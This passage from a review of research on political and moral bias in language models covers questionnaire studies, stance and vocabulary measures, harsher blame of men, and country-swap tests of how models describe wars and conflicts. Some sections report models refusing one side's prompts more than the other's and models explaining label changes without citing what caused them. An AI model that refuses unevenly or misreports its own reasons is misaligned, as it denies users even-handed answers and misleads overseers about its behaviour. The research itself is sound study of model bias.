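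Zhang and colleagues' main result is more useful because it concerns combinations of acts, and parties to a conflict have long and mixed records. They described each person by two acts, and the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how models rated the person. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Every model rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, even though the summed ratings were nearly equal. So ratings of single acts don't fully predict how models judge a person with two acts, let alone an army with a ten-year record.

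Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, offer some evidence that any lean is widely shared among models. They gave a newer moral foundations questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of about 500 people in each country. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. The average Chinese respondent's answers were also slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people, which shows how much values vary within a country, but the effect was substantially larger for every model. This makes Kling's American categories a little more applicable to Chinese models than one might expect, though it doesn't show which category they would favour.

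### Do answers to questionnaires predict what models write?

All of these studies assume that a model's answers to short questions reveal something about its behaviour elsewhere. This is often reasonable for people, because psychologists have checked many questionnaires against behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did the same kind of check on 17 models, using established tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations.

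They paired each test with a task that resembles ordinary use. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, and to test for racism, they had them recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users. To test morality, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether an employee should respect her boss's wish to keep colleagues out of an event. A model scored high on authority if its advice usually upheld authority.

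Across models, test scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low score for sexism but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and kindness. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and one small Qwen model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Yet the tests correlated with one another much as they do in people, so a researcher who looked only at the tests could easily have believed the scores.

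Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. *GYROval* (2026) similarly describes models that answer related questionnaire items consistently but become less consistent on everyday queries, perhaps because the items' wording makes the socially desirable answer obvious. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models' concrete judgements diverged from their abstract principles, and their moral justifications changed with the user's apparent identity. However, *GYROval* also cites work that found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

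Jung and colleagues' correlations compare models with one another. They show that a model's purity score does not predict whether its advice favours purity, but not whether a lean common to all the models carries over from tests to writing. If every model rated harm more severely than people do and also wrote a lot about victims, the correlation across models could still be zero. So the prediction from Kirgis's ratings might be correct for models in general even if the ratings don't predict which model will use the most oppression language. A researcher would have to examine the models' writing to find out.

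### What models write about political issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* to measure the stances language models take when writing about political issues. They extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Combining the templates with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models that were current in November 2024, using 1,000 of the templates and collecting five responses to each prompt. A language model then rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, and labelled refusals separately.

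Every model had a clear default stance on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues, meaning at least half of its texts on the issue fell into the same category. That category was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini was consistently neutral or ambivalent about the ethics of abortion, and consistently negative about domestic violence and the Holocaust. But it was consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which many Americans oppose.

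Röttger and colleagues found that the models were very similar. They differed greatly on only two issues, China's political system and its internet restrictions, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable or more neutral than the others. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which there was data on American voters. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a website, and nobody knows whether the 20 issues are typical of American politics.

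None of this establishes which moral language the models used. For instance, all the models consistently opposed the death penalty, more so than Democratic voters, who were almost evenly divided. But a text can oppose or support executions on any of the three axes, as these invented sentences show.

| | Against the death penalty | For the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression axis | "Courts send poor defendants to die for crimes that rich ones survive." | "Men who prey on the powerless should pay with their lives." |
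| Liberty axis | "No government should have the power to kill its citizens." | "A murderer takes away every choice his victim had, and forfeits his own." |
| Order axis | "Civilized countries gave up executions along with torture." | "A society that spares its worst killers has stopped defending itself." |

A judge that measures stance would put all three sentences in the left-hand column in the same category. Stance is even less informative for wars. IssueBench includes the Yugoslav Wars among its issues, and a negative response about them could blame Serbia, NATO, nationalism or the collapse of a state. Researchers could still code responses to the same prompts for the axes, which would take much less work than designing a new study.

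Röttger and colleagues also found that the more positively GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly negative text when the prompt called for one (a correlation of −0.65). Nobody has tested whether moral frames behave the same way, but if they do, a user who asks for a conservative account of a conflict may get one with oppression language mixed in.

### What is said and how it is said

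*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes stance from wording. Two texts can support the same policy but use different vocabulary and emphasize different facts. The oppression, liberty and order axes mostly describe these differences in vocabulary and emphasis.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) looked at vocabulary directly. Its publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative American think tank that describes its mission as advancing economic opportunity, individual liberty and the rule of law. The institute's outlook probably influenced which questions seemed worth asking, much as Kling's libertarianism did, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

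Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, and 1,000 that Republicans use much more. He had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and checked whose phrases they used more. All the conversational models were closer to the Democrats. Models that had not yet been post-trained leaned the same way, but much less. When Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated strongly (0.80) with published ratings of the outlets' bias, so the method picks up something about political slant.

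The phrases fit Kling's axes only partly. On the Democratic side, "voting rights" and "African Americans" often appear in arguments about oppression, but "affordable care" is a policy. On the Republican side, "religious freedom", "tax increases" and "government spending" suggest the liberty axis, while "southern border", "illegal immigrants" and "national defense" are closer to order. A model that uses few Republican phrases might therefore be avoiding either axis or both. This seems to conflict with the prediction from Kirgis's ratings that models use more liberty language than people do, but both results can be true because Kirgis's liberty scene is about a domineering man and the Republican phrases are about the state.

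Rozado points out a simpler explanation for some of his result, which is that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, so any fluent writer would seem to lean Democratic. A model he trained on right-wing material used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, while its left-wing counterpart leaned heavily the other way. That asymmetry is consistent with a measure that favours Democratic phrases, though Rozado notes that the left-wing model may simply have been more extreme. The prompts may also have contributed, because one of the topics he asked the models about, "voting rights", is itself one of the Democratic phrases. But the topics also included Second Amendment rights and states' rights, so they didn't all favour one party.

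### The same misconduct by men and women

A more controlled experiment, on quarrels between individuals, comes closer to testing whether models assign blame by group. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly and asks for the model's opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and diverts the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Each scenario uses a form of identity swap, with two versions that describe the same misconduct, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

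Ten models responded to both versions, and another model measured how each response treated the narrator. The figures below are averages over the ten models.

| Response to the man minus response to the woman | Intimate relationships | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity, on a scale from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Responses that put all the blame on the narrator, in percentage points | +23 | +6 |
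| Share of the response that shows empathy for the narrator, in percentage points | −9 | −4 |

The gap was in the same direction for all ten models on almost every measure. Using a different model as the judge hardly changed the results, and human annotators who didn't know the narrator's gender mostly agreed with the judge about which response was harsher. Extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce the gap, and in a set of Qwen models, the larger ones had a larger gap.

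These results would make sense if models used the oppression axis in the way Kling attributes to progressives, treating some groups as standing oppressors. A man who controls his girlfriend's money would then be seen as an example of male domination, while a woman who does the same to her boyfriend would be seen as having a personal problem. But a traditional view of the sexes, which is closer to the order axis, could produce the same gap. Someone who thinks that men should protect women, and should know better, would also be harder on the man. Si and colleagues measured blame and empathy without coding the moral reasons behind them, so their experiment is evidence about how models cast men and women in these roles, but it can't separate the two explanations.

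Part of the gap in intimate relationships may also be defensible, because a careful adviser might reasonably worry more about where mild violence will lead when a man uses it against a woman. The public disputes avoid some of this difficulty because the other person has no stated gender, whereas in the intimate scenarios the partner's gender changes with the narrator's. In the public disputes, the models judged the misconduct about equally severe whoever committed it, but still blamed men somewhat more. This gap is smaller but is clearer evidence of a double standard. Whether models treat armies or ethnic groups similarly is a separate question, since a war rarely has a single narrator who admits to the misconduct.

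### Dislike of harm and other explanations

These results loosely agree. The models in studies by Kirgis, Röttger and colleagues, and Rozado all resembled American liberals or Democrats more than the average American, even though the studies used quite different methods. A reasonable guess is therefore that models use the oppression axis more, and the order axis less, than a politically mixed group of Americans would. This guess rests entirely on inference, and the newest rankings of moral violations, which put sanctity ahead of fairness, count somewhat against it. There is no comparable case for a liberty default, because the evidence changes with the definition of "liberty".

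A general bias against harm could explain much of the same evidence without any political lean. Kirgis found that models' ratings for care correlated with their ratings for sanctity and authority, but not strongly with those for fairness, even though moral foundations theory groups fairness with care. He suspects this is because every company tries to prevent toxic output. A model with only a bias against harm would write at length about the dead and injured in a war, but it might do so for both sides and without calling either an oppressor. Its accounts would score high on care and low on all three axes.

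Honesty training is another possible explanation. Scenes about loyalty often involve someone who tells an unwelcome truth, such as the employee who admits that his company had a bad year. Kirgis suggests that companies train their models to be honest, which may also make them more lenient about disloyalty. If so, the largest gap in his data would have little to do with the order axis. Röttger and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. They also cite research in which training models to be truthful moved them to the left.

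The cause may not matter much to someone reading a model's description, but the explanations predict different descriptions of conflicts. A researcher could ask models to describe two versions of an attack, with the same number of deaths, that differ only in whether the attacker is a powerful army or a small militia. If models describe harm negatively in general, the two accounts should be about equally severe and contain similar moral language. If they default to the oppression axis, they should mention domination and injustice far more often when the army attacks, and this difference should be larger than in accounts of the same attacks written by a politically mixed panel of people.

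## How do models describe the two sides in armed conflicts?

Researchers have run several tests on how models describe real wars, which are much closer to Kling's subject than everyday misdeeds are. Nearly all of these tests ask which side a model favours. Like a stance on the death penalty, the side a model favours is compatible with any of the three axes, as this invented passage about an invented war illustrates:

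"Norland's army has shelled the town of Vesk for a month. A great power is once again punishing the small people it ruled for a century. It wants to force them at gunpoint to live under a government they never chose. Norland has also fired on three hospitals, which no civilized country does."

The sentence about a great power uses the oppression axis, the one about gunpoint uses the liberty axis, and the one about hospitals uses the order axis. All three condemn Norland, so a test that measured only which side a model sympathizes with could not distinguish them.

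### The same crime with the countries exchanged

The most careful of these tests, *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), swaps the identities of the two countries in a conflict. It uses 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, written with help from postdoctoral researchers in international law. Most are war crimes (28) or crimes against humanity (19), and the rest are genocide, aggression and violations of maritime law. In one scenario, an army drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill one suspected militant, and kills 106 civilians. The only difference between its two versions is whether Russia bombs Ukrainian civilians or Ukraine bombs Russian civilians. The events take place in 2028, so no model can have read about them in training.

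Each prompt sets one of four tasks: classify the crime in law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker, or argue the victim's case. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then compares the two answers on five dimensions, scoring each from 0 (no difference in treatment) to 3 (a large one):

- framing, meaning loaded or neutral wording
- severity, or how serious the harm sounds
- argument, or how fully the answer argues each side
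- legal standards, or which rules the answer applies
- attribution, or how directly the answer assigns responsibility

The total runs from 0 to 15, and a higher score means less even treatment.

Two long answers always differ somewhat, so a score means little without a comparison. Abboud and colleagues therefore compared 16 contested pairs of countries with 16 control pairs. A pair counts as contested if the two countries' forces have fought since 2020 (Russia and Ukraine) or if they have a militarized dispute without such clashes (China and the United States). Eight of the control pairs are real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight are fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model that treats France and Germany as unevenly as Russia and Ukraine is inconsistent, but its uneven treatment isn't evidence of political bias.

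They tested seven models whose weights anyone can download, on 5,600 pairs of prompts in total.

| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Contested prompt pairs where the model disputed the scenario for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
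| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

All seven models were less even-handed with contested pairs than with controls. A second judge from another company gave higher scores throughout but ranked the models in almost the same order.

The researchers also measured how much the answers vary for non-political reasons. They kept the countries in place and changed only the opening line, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". On the contested scenarios, this change produced an average score of 2.54, while exchanging the countries produced 3.78. The exchange therefore added 1.24 points, and about two thirds of the apparent unevenness would have been there without it. On the control scenarios, the exchange added 0.57 points, so even harmless country names make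 some difference.

Argument had the highest of the five scores, but its score was nearly as high when only the opening line changed. Framing is more informative because in six of the seven models it rose more than any other dimension between control and contested pairs, by an average of 0.31 points, followed by attribution (0.25) and severity (0.24). The framing score also roughly doubled, from 0.30 when the prompt was reworded to 0.62 when the countries were exchanged.

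The study is direct evidence that models treat warring countries unevenly, but only indirect evidence about which moral axes they use. It uses "framing" to mean loaded language, such as "aggressive actions" where the other answer has "defensive measures". Those words indicate who is at fault, but not whether that side is presented as an oppressor, a tyrant or a barbarian. The prompts also ask for legal analysis, so many of the sentences probably use none of the axes.

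### Refusals and doubted facts

Some of the unevenness comes from models disputing the scenario when one country is the attacker but not when the other is. Qwen3.5-397B accepted without comment that Saudi Arabia had bombed the apartment building in Eastville. When Yemen was the attacker, the model first objected that Yemen's forces could not drop such a bomb, then analysed the crime. The objection may well be accurate, but it would leave a reader of both answers with more doubt about Yemen's crime than about Saudi Arabia's.

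Answers that dispute the scenario account for much of the result for the two Qwen models. Excluding pairs in which either answer does so lowers Qwen3.5-122B's score on contested countries from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the models to assume that the stated facts were accurate also made both Qwen models and MiniMax more even-handed. Moving the scenarios to 2023, a year covered by the models' training data, made Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax less even-handed. Abboud and colleagues infer that a model compares each scenario with what it learned in training and disputes the version that fits less well. This is a different fault from preferring one of the countries, but it can mislead a user just as much.

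GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score on contested pairs partly because it refused about 21% of the contested prompts. It usually refused both versions, which the judge counted as equal treatment.

Refusals affect any study of the axes because they contain no moral language. If a model declines to discuss one army's crimes but discusses the other's at length, its texts will condemn the second army more often, whichever axis it uses most. A count of oppression sentences would then partly measure which questions the model answers.

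### Which countries do models favour?

The appendix of *Poli-Bias* reports which country the answers favored. For each pair of answers, the researchers added up the judge's verdicts on the five dimensions and recorded a lean if the total favored one country clearly enough. About 69% of the contested pairs had a lean. Two human annotators, who did not see the judge's verdicts, nearly always named the same country as the judge when both named one.

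The table shows the share of leaning pairs that favoured the first country. Its last two columns come from a smaller sample, which the judge scored once with the countries' names visible and once with them hidden.

| | Full study | Sample, names visible | Same sample, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel over Iran | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| South Korea over North Korea | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine over Russia | 86% | 82% | 72% |
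| United States over China | 76% | 79% | 54% |
| India over Pakistan | 72% | 61% | 67% |
| Ethiopia over Eritrea | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| Kosovo over Serbia | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Aurelia over Ferrum (fictional) | 76% | 82% | 50% |

Models can't have political opinions about the fictional countries Aurelia and Ferrum, yet Aurelia came out ahead in 76% of the leaning pairs, perhaps because its name sounds nicer. A lean of about 70% between real countries is therefore weak evidence of a political opinion. The leans towards Israel, South Korea and Ukraine are larger, but those towards Israel and South Korea shrink a good deal when the judge can't see the countries' names. Either the judge is biased about Iran and North Korea, or the names let it make legitimate use of relevant background knowledge. Abboud and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. The sample is also small,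 with about 20 to 40 leaning pairs for each pair of contested countries.

The lean towards Ukraine is the best supported, and an earlier study also found it. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) gave five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mirrored statements about Russia and Ukraine. The models scored the sentiment of each statement from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). On average, all five gave higher scores when Ukraine was the one acting, whether the deed was good or bad. The exceptions were positive statements about fighting, which the models scored higher when Russia was the one acting. These scores don't show which moral axis a model used, because each is a single number given without reasons.

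Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) examined wording more directly in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*. They matched neutral English statements of events in the Russia-Ukraine war with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram channels. For each event, they then measured which of the two texts a model's own text was closer to in meaning. The models had leanings of their own that persisted when the prompt changed and that standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

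Shabat and colleagues also examined how each model expressed its leaning, using five categories: narrative framing, emotional manipulation, the credibility of sources, social pressure and identity, and place names. None of these categories matches the oppression, liberty or order axis. Writing "Kyiv" rather than "Kiev", for example, may reveal a sympathy without any moral language. Similarity to one side's texts doesn't identify an axis either, because each side accuses the other of genocide, so a text full of oppression language could resemble either side's press. But if someone first coded the reference texts for the three axes, the same distance measure could show whether a model's accounts are closer to the oppression texts or the order texts within each camp.

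Models' descriptions of the two sides also differ in a way that has little to do with sympathy. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* counts phrases in four models' texts about the war.

In the model texts studied in this 2026 paper, the pattern "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appears 30 times, and its counterpart, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, appears 6 times. All four models usually mentioned Russia first and made it the subject of sentences more often than Ukraine. They sometimes discussed what would happen if Russia succeeded, but never what would happen if Ukraine did. The texts present Ukraine as reacting to what Russia does. But a sentence about an army advancing despite resistance is mostly strategic. It doesn't imply support for Russia, and it uses none of Kling's axes.

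### Choosing between two national histories

Models can also favor one side in conflicts that ended long ago. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from 55 historical conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, from the First Opium War to the Korean War and later. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two national viewpoints, then either chose one viewpoint or answered that both were equally correct or that both were wrong.

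| Events between the United States and China | American view | Chinese view | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Chinese) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (American) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

A developer's home country doesn't predict these choices very well. The Russian model chose American viewpoints even over Soviet ones in 64% of cases, while one of the American models usually declined to choose. Asking the models to be unbiased changed little. The percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on only 14 events, with three answers for each.

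Salnikov and colleagues then tested whether the models were responding to the arguments or to the countries' names. When the prompt stated which country held each viewpoint, GPT-4o-mini chose the American one 71% of the time. When the researchers swapped the names, the model chose the view labelled with either country at most 31% of the time, and most often called both views wrong. Names and arguments may both matter, or the model may have detected that the labels didn't match the views.

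This is the only one of these studies in which a model chooses between two written interpretations, so it could provide evidence about the axes if someone coded the interpretations for them. A British account of the Opium War might appeal to free trade, and a Chinese one to foreign domination. If many pairs differ this way, a model that prefers the British account may be choosing the liberty frame over the oppression frame rather than Britain over China. However, language models wrote some of the interpretations, which the researchers then reviewed and edited, so the texts may already reflect how those models frame conflicts.

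The preferences are also easy to override. Told to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese viewpoint 95% of the time.

### Battles and attacks on civilians

The parties discussed so far have been countries. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) studied conflicts in Nigeria and Cameroon, where armies and police fight rebels and militias. They had models sort short descriptions of events into six categories, including battles, in which armed groups fight each other, and violence against civilians. The correct answers came from ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world. Muki and Owolabi call battles legitimate, in the sense that the laws of war permit armed groups to fight each other but not to attack civilians.

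| Errors on events in Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians | Violence against civilians labelled as battles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The four general-purpose models made the first kind of error more often than the second. The last two models, which Muki and Owolabi trained on about 81,000 African events from ACLED, made few errors of either kind.

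A model that mislabels a battle as an attack on civilians introduces a victim and a villain. This fits two axes equally well, since the villain could be a powerful group that preys on a weaker one or a gang of barbarians. The error could also reflect the general aversion to harm that may explain much of the research on moral values. If a description mentions deaths, a small model may choose the category that sounds worst. All four general models have seven billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

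Muki and Owolabi also report that models favour the state. In Nigeria, the general models labelled events involving state forces "violence against civilians" 18 to 36 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. I doubt that most of this gap is bias, but if it were, it would fit the order axis and count against an oppression default.

AfroConfliBERT classified 97% of the Nigerian events correctly but still shows a gap of 31 points. Its few errors can't explain most of that gap, so state forces must have committed fewer of the attacks on civilians in the sample, at least as ACLED recorded them.

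The models' errors are better evidence, and they are mixed. In Nigeria, Mistral missed attacks on civilians by state forces 22.5 percentage points more often than attacks by other groups. OLMo's gap there was 12.5 points in the same direction, but in Cameroon it was better at recognizing attacks by the state. The researchers also changed the actors named in some descriptions, for instance from "police" to "unidentified armed group". In Cameroon, these edits changed the models' labels no more often than neutral edits did.

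Loaded phrases had a clearer effect. Adding the word "unprovoked" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed 21% of the labels, compared with about 4% for neutral edits, but it had no significant effect in Cameroon. Adding "violating human rights" changed 66.7% of labels in Cameroon, but that was only four of six cases. When the models explained their changed labels, they seldom mentioned the added phrase, so asking a model why it labeled an event an attack on civilians is unlikely to reveal what influenced the label.

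### Israel and Palestine

The evidence on which side models favour in Gaza, Kling's main example of a foreign conflict, is poor. *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict* (Attia, 2026) compared how Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT responded to 13 caption requests between May and July 2024. Each request had a version that named the parties and a "neutralized" version that didn't. According to the paper's tables, Gemini refused seven of the requests that named the parties and none of the neutralized ones. ChatGPT refused four that named the parties and one that was neutralized.

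Several problems make these results hard to use. Nearly all the requests criticize Israel or news coverage sympathetic to it, with phrases such as "the massacre Israel is committing" and "stolen land". Attia never swapped the parties, so Gemini might have refused equally harsh captions about Palestinians too. Removing the names also removes the accusation against a particular country, so a refusal of the named version could be a response to the names or to the accusation. Attia ran each request only once, and the paper still contains a placeholder where ChatGPT's version should be. According to the text, Gemini refused a caption about harassment by soldiers and ChatGPT answered some requests, but the tables list that caption as generated and those requests as refused.

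Even a flawless version of this study would provide little evidence about which moral frame models use by default, because a request for a caption about a massacre already supplies the moral language. A model may refuse because the accusation is unproven, rather than because it avoids describing conflicts in terms of oppression.

A simpler comparison from the same year did swap the two sides. 404 Media's *Google's Gemini AI doesn't want to talk about Palestine* reported that Gemini would answer "where is Israel?" but not "where is Palestine?". Gemini treated the two unevenly, but geography questions contain no moral frame, and a crude word filter could explain the difference.

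Studies of ChatGPT disagree about whether it favors a side and, if so, which one. Attia concluded that it was neutral. King, Abbas and Jegic (2026), in *The political economy of AI*, found an anti-Palestinian bias in its texts, partly because the texts left out legal and historical context, such as the Palestinians' status as refugees. Such omissions could affect where a text falls on the axes, because an account that leaves out how people became refugees has less material for a story of oppression, even if it never mentions terrorism or civilization. But whether something is missing depends on what the reader expected to find, and human reporting doesn't provide a fixed standard. Kaur and Arora found that American, British and Middle Eastern news outlets differed substantially in whom they presented as the assailants and the victims of this war.

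*Poli-Bias* has the best design of these studies, but it also doesn't settle which side models favour. Answers favoured Israel in 102 pairs and Palestine in 75, with no clear lean in another 82. When the judge was prompted separately to say only which side the answers favoured, the overall result favoured Palestine instead.

### When a side can reveal an axis

The best-supported finding about sides is that models treat Ukraine more kindly than Russia. This is compatible with any default frame, because many Western readers can side against Russia under all three. They can see it as a former imperial ruler (oppression), as a dictatorship that forces its rule on others (liberty), or as a state that has broken the rules civilized countries live by (order). A model's sympathies indicate its default frame only in conflicts where the frames lead to different sides.

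Gaza would be a better test, because Kling's three readings of that conflict don't all favor the same side. Fighting between police and armed groups would also be a better test, because the police get the benefit of the doubt only on the order axis. But in these cases the studies conflict or the results are too mixed to interpret. Even a clear result would only be suggestive, because people sometimes use the language of civilization against Israel or the police.

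A model may also change its axis when the parties change places, as one example in *Poli-Bias* hints. In the scenario, one country's army abducts 3,500 children from communities of the other and forces them to fight. Mistral-Small-3.2 discussed whether the crime might be genocide or ethnic persecution when Azerbaijan's army took Armenian children, but not when Armenia's army took Azerbaijani children. Both answers condemned the crime in legal terms, but only the first raised the possibility that one people was persecuting another, which is the core of the oppression axis.

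This example is not typical, because the researchers chose it by a fixed rule from among the more uneven pairs. They have released the models' answers, so coders could check whether the pattern recurs by labelling the axis used in the answers to both versions of each scenario. If it does, a model may have no single default for armed conflicts. It might describe one army's attack in terms of oppression, and the same attack by another army in terms of order or in plain legal terms.

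## Does the default change with the language of the prompt?

Studies that use only English prompts, such as *Poli-Bias*, may not describe what people see when they write in other languages. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 one English document and asked about it once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. In the document, from May 2019, Ukrainian activists, think tanks and other civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, such as not negotiating separately with Russia. The two answers largely agreed on the facts, including what kinds of groups had signed it and that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote, but they described the signatories very differently.

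| | Asked in Russian | Asked in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The document | "Manifesto of limited sovereignty" | "Political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
| The signatories | "Quasi-elite" | "Professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| What they do | "Ideological supervision" | "Normative restraint of power from below" |
| Closest moral language | Populist, with some oppression | Liberty |

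The last row is an interpretation, since Smirnov did not use Kling's categories. In the Russian answer, an unelected elite overrides the voters, which is the populist story that Kling struggled to place. The phrase "limited sovereignty" also suggests foreign control, which hints at the oppression axis. In the Ukrainian answer, citizens restrain the people who govern them, which is closer to the liberty axis. A coder could also put the Russian answer under liberty by treating the activists as the coercers. The change in roles is clearer than the change in axis, because the signatories are close to villains in the Russian answer and legitimate critics in the Ukrainian one.

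Smirnov ran each conversation once and interpreted the answers himself, so some of the difference could be due to chance or to his interpretation. He also had no English conversation for comparison. In each conversation, ChatGPT translated the document into Russian or Ukrainian before analysing it, so part of the difference may have started in the translations.

### Prompt language and the developer's country

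Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in 112 languages. Each language's score was the models' average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, so negative scores favour Ukraine. The scores favoured Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but by different amounts. They were −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

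The differences partly follow world politics. Countries whose languages produced relatively Russia-leaning answers tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to have given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Some of the variation may also come from models' poor performance in some languages. If a model processes Sango very poorly, for example, it may rate both sides near the middle, which alone would bring the balance closer to zero.

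Chupilkin's statements also mix several moral frames. One attributes the invasion to Russian "ambitions to dominate Ukraine", which suggests the oppression axis, while another makes a legal argument based on internationally recognized borders. A researcher could group the statements by axis and check whether models favour different kinds of argument in different languages.

The developer's country might matter as much as the language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) examined both in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, using 19 models from developers in the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced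 relatively favourable descriptions of figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian prompts produced descriptions more critical of the West, and Chinese prompts produced descriptions more favourable to China.

Sorting the models by region instead of language gave broadly similar divisions, and the effects of region and language reinforced each other. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, and Soviet and North Korean leaders much less favourably. The open request resembles what a user might type, so these results are better evidence about defaults than a questionnaire would be, but they don't show whether a model was using the oppression, liberty or order frame.

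*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared the two influences more directly. It took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Two American and two Chinese models wrote about all 60 in English and in Chinese, with 36,000 prompts for each model. Another model labelled the stance of each text.

| | China-related issues: positive texts, English → Chinese | US-related issues: negative texts, English → Chinese |
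|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | 11% → 31% | 11% → 8% |
| Llama 3.3 (American) | 12% → 22% | 18% → 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | 16% → 38% | 19% → 30% |
| Qwen-3 (Chinese) | 13% → 39% | 19% → 30% |

In Chinese, all four models wrote more positively about the China-related issues, but only the Chinese models wrote more negatively about the US-related ones. On average, changing the language shifted the mix of stances slightly more than changing the developer's country did (0.066 against 0.056 on a measure that is 0 for identical mixes). Language tended to matter more on the China-related issues, and the developer's country on the US-related ones. A positive stance on an issue is not always favorable to the country involved, since one of the US-related issues is "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S."

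*Clash of Languages* reports a much wider gap. Eleven models wrote supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages. The researchers then measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its supporting and opposing ones. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%.

But only 12% of the variation was systematic, and the rest came from differences between texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language. Language therefore explains about 7% of the variation among individual texts, so one answer in Hindi is weak evidence of how a model usually writes in Hindi. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. If the axes behave the same way, a model might use more order language in Arabic than in Japanese about one war and less about another.

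### Differences in moral vocabulary

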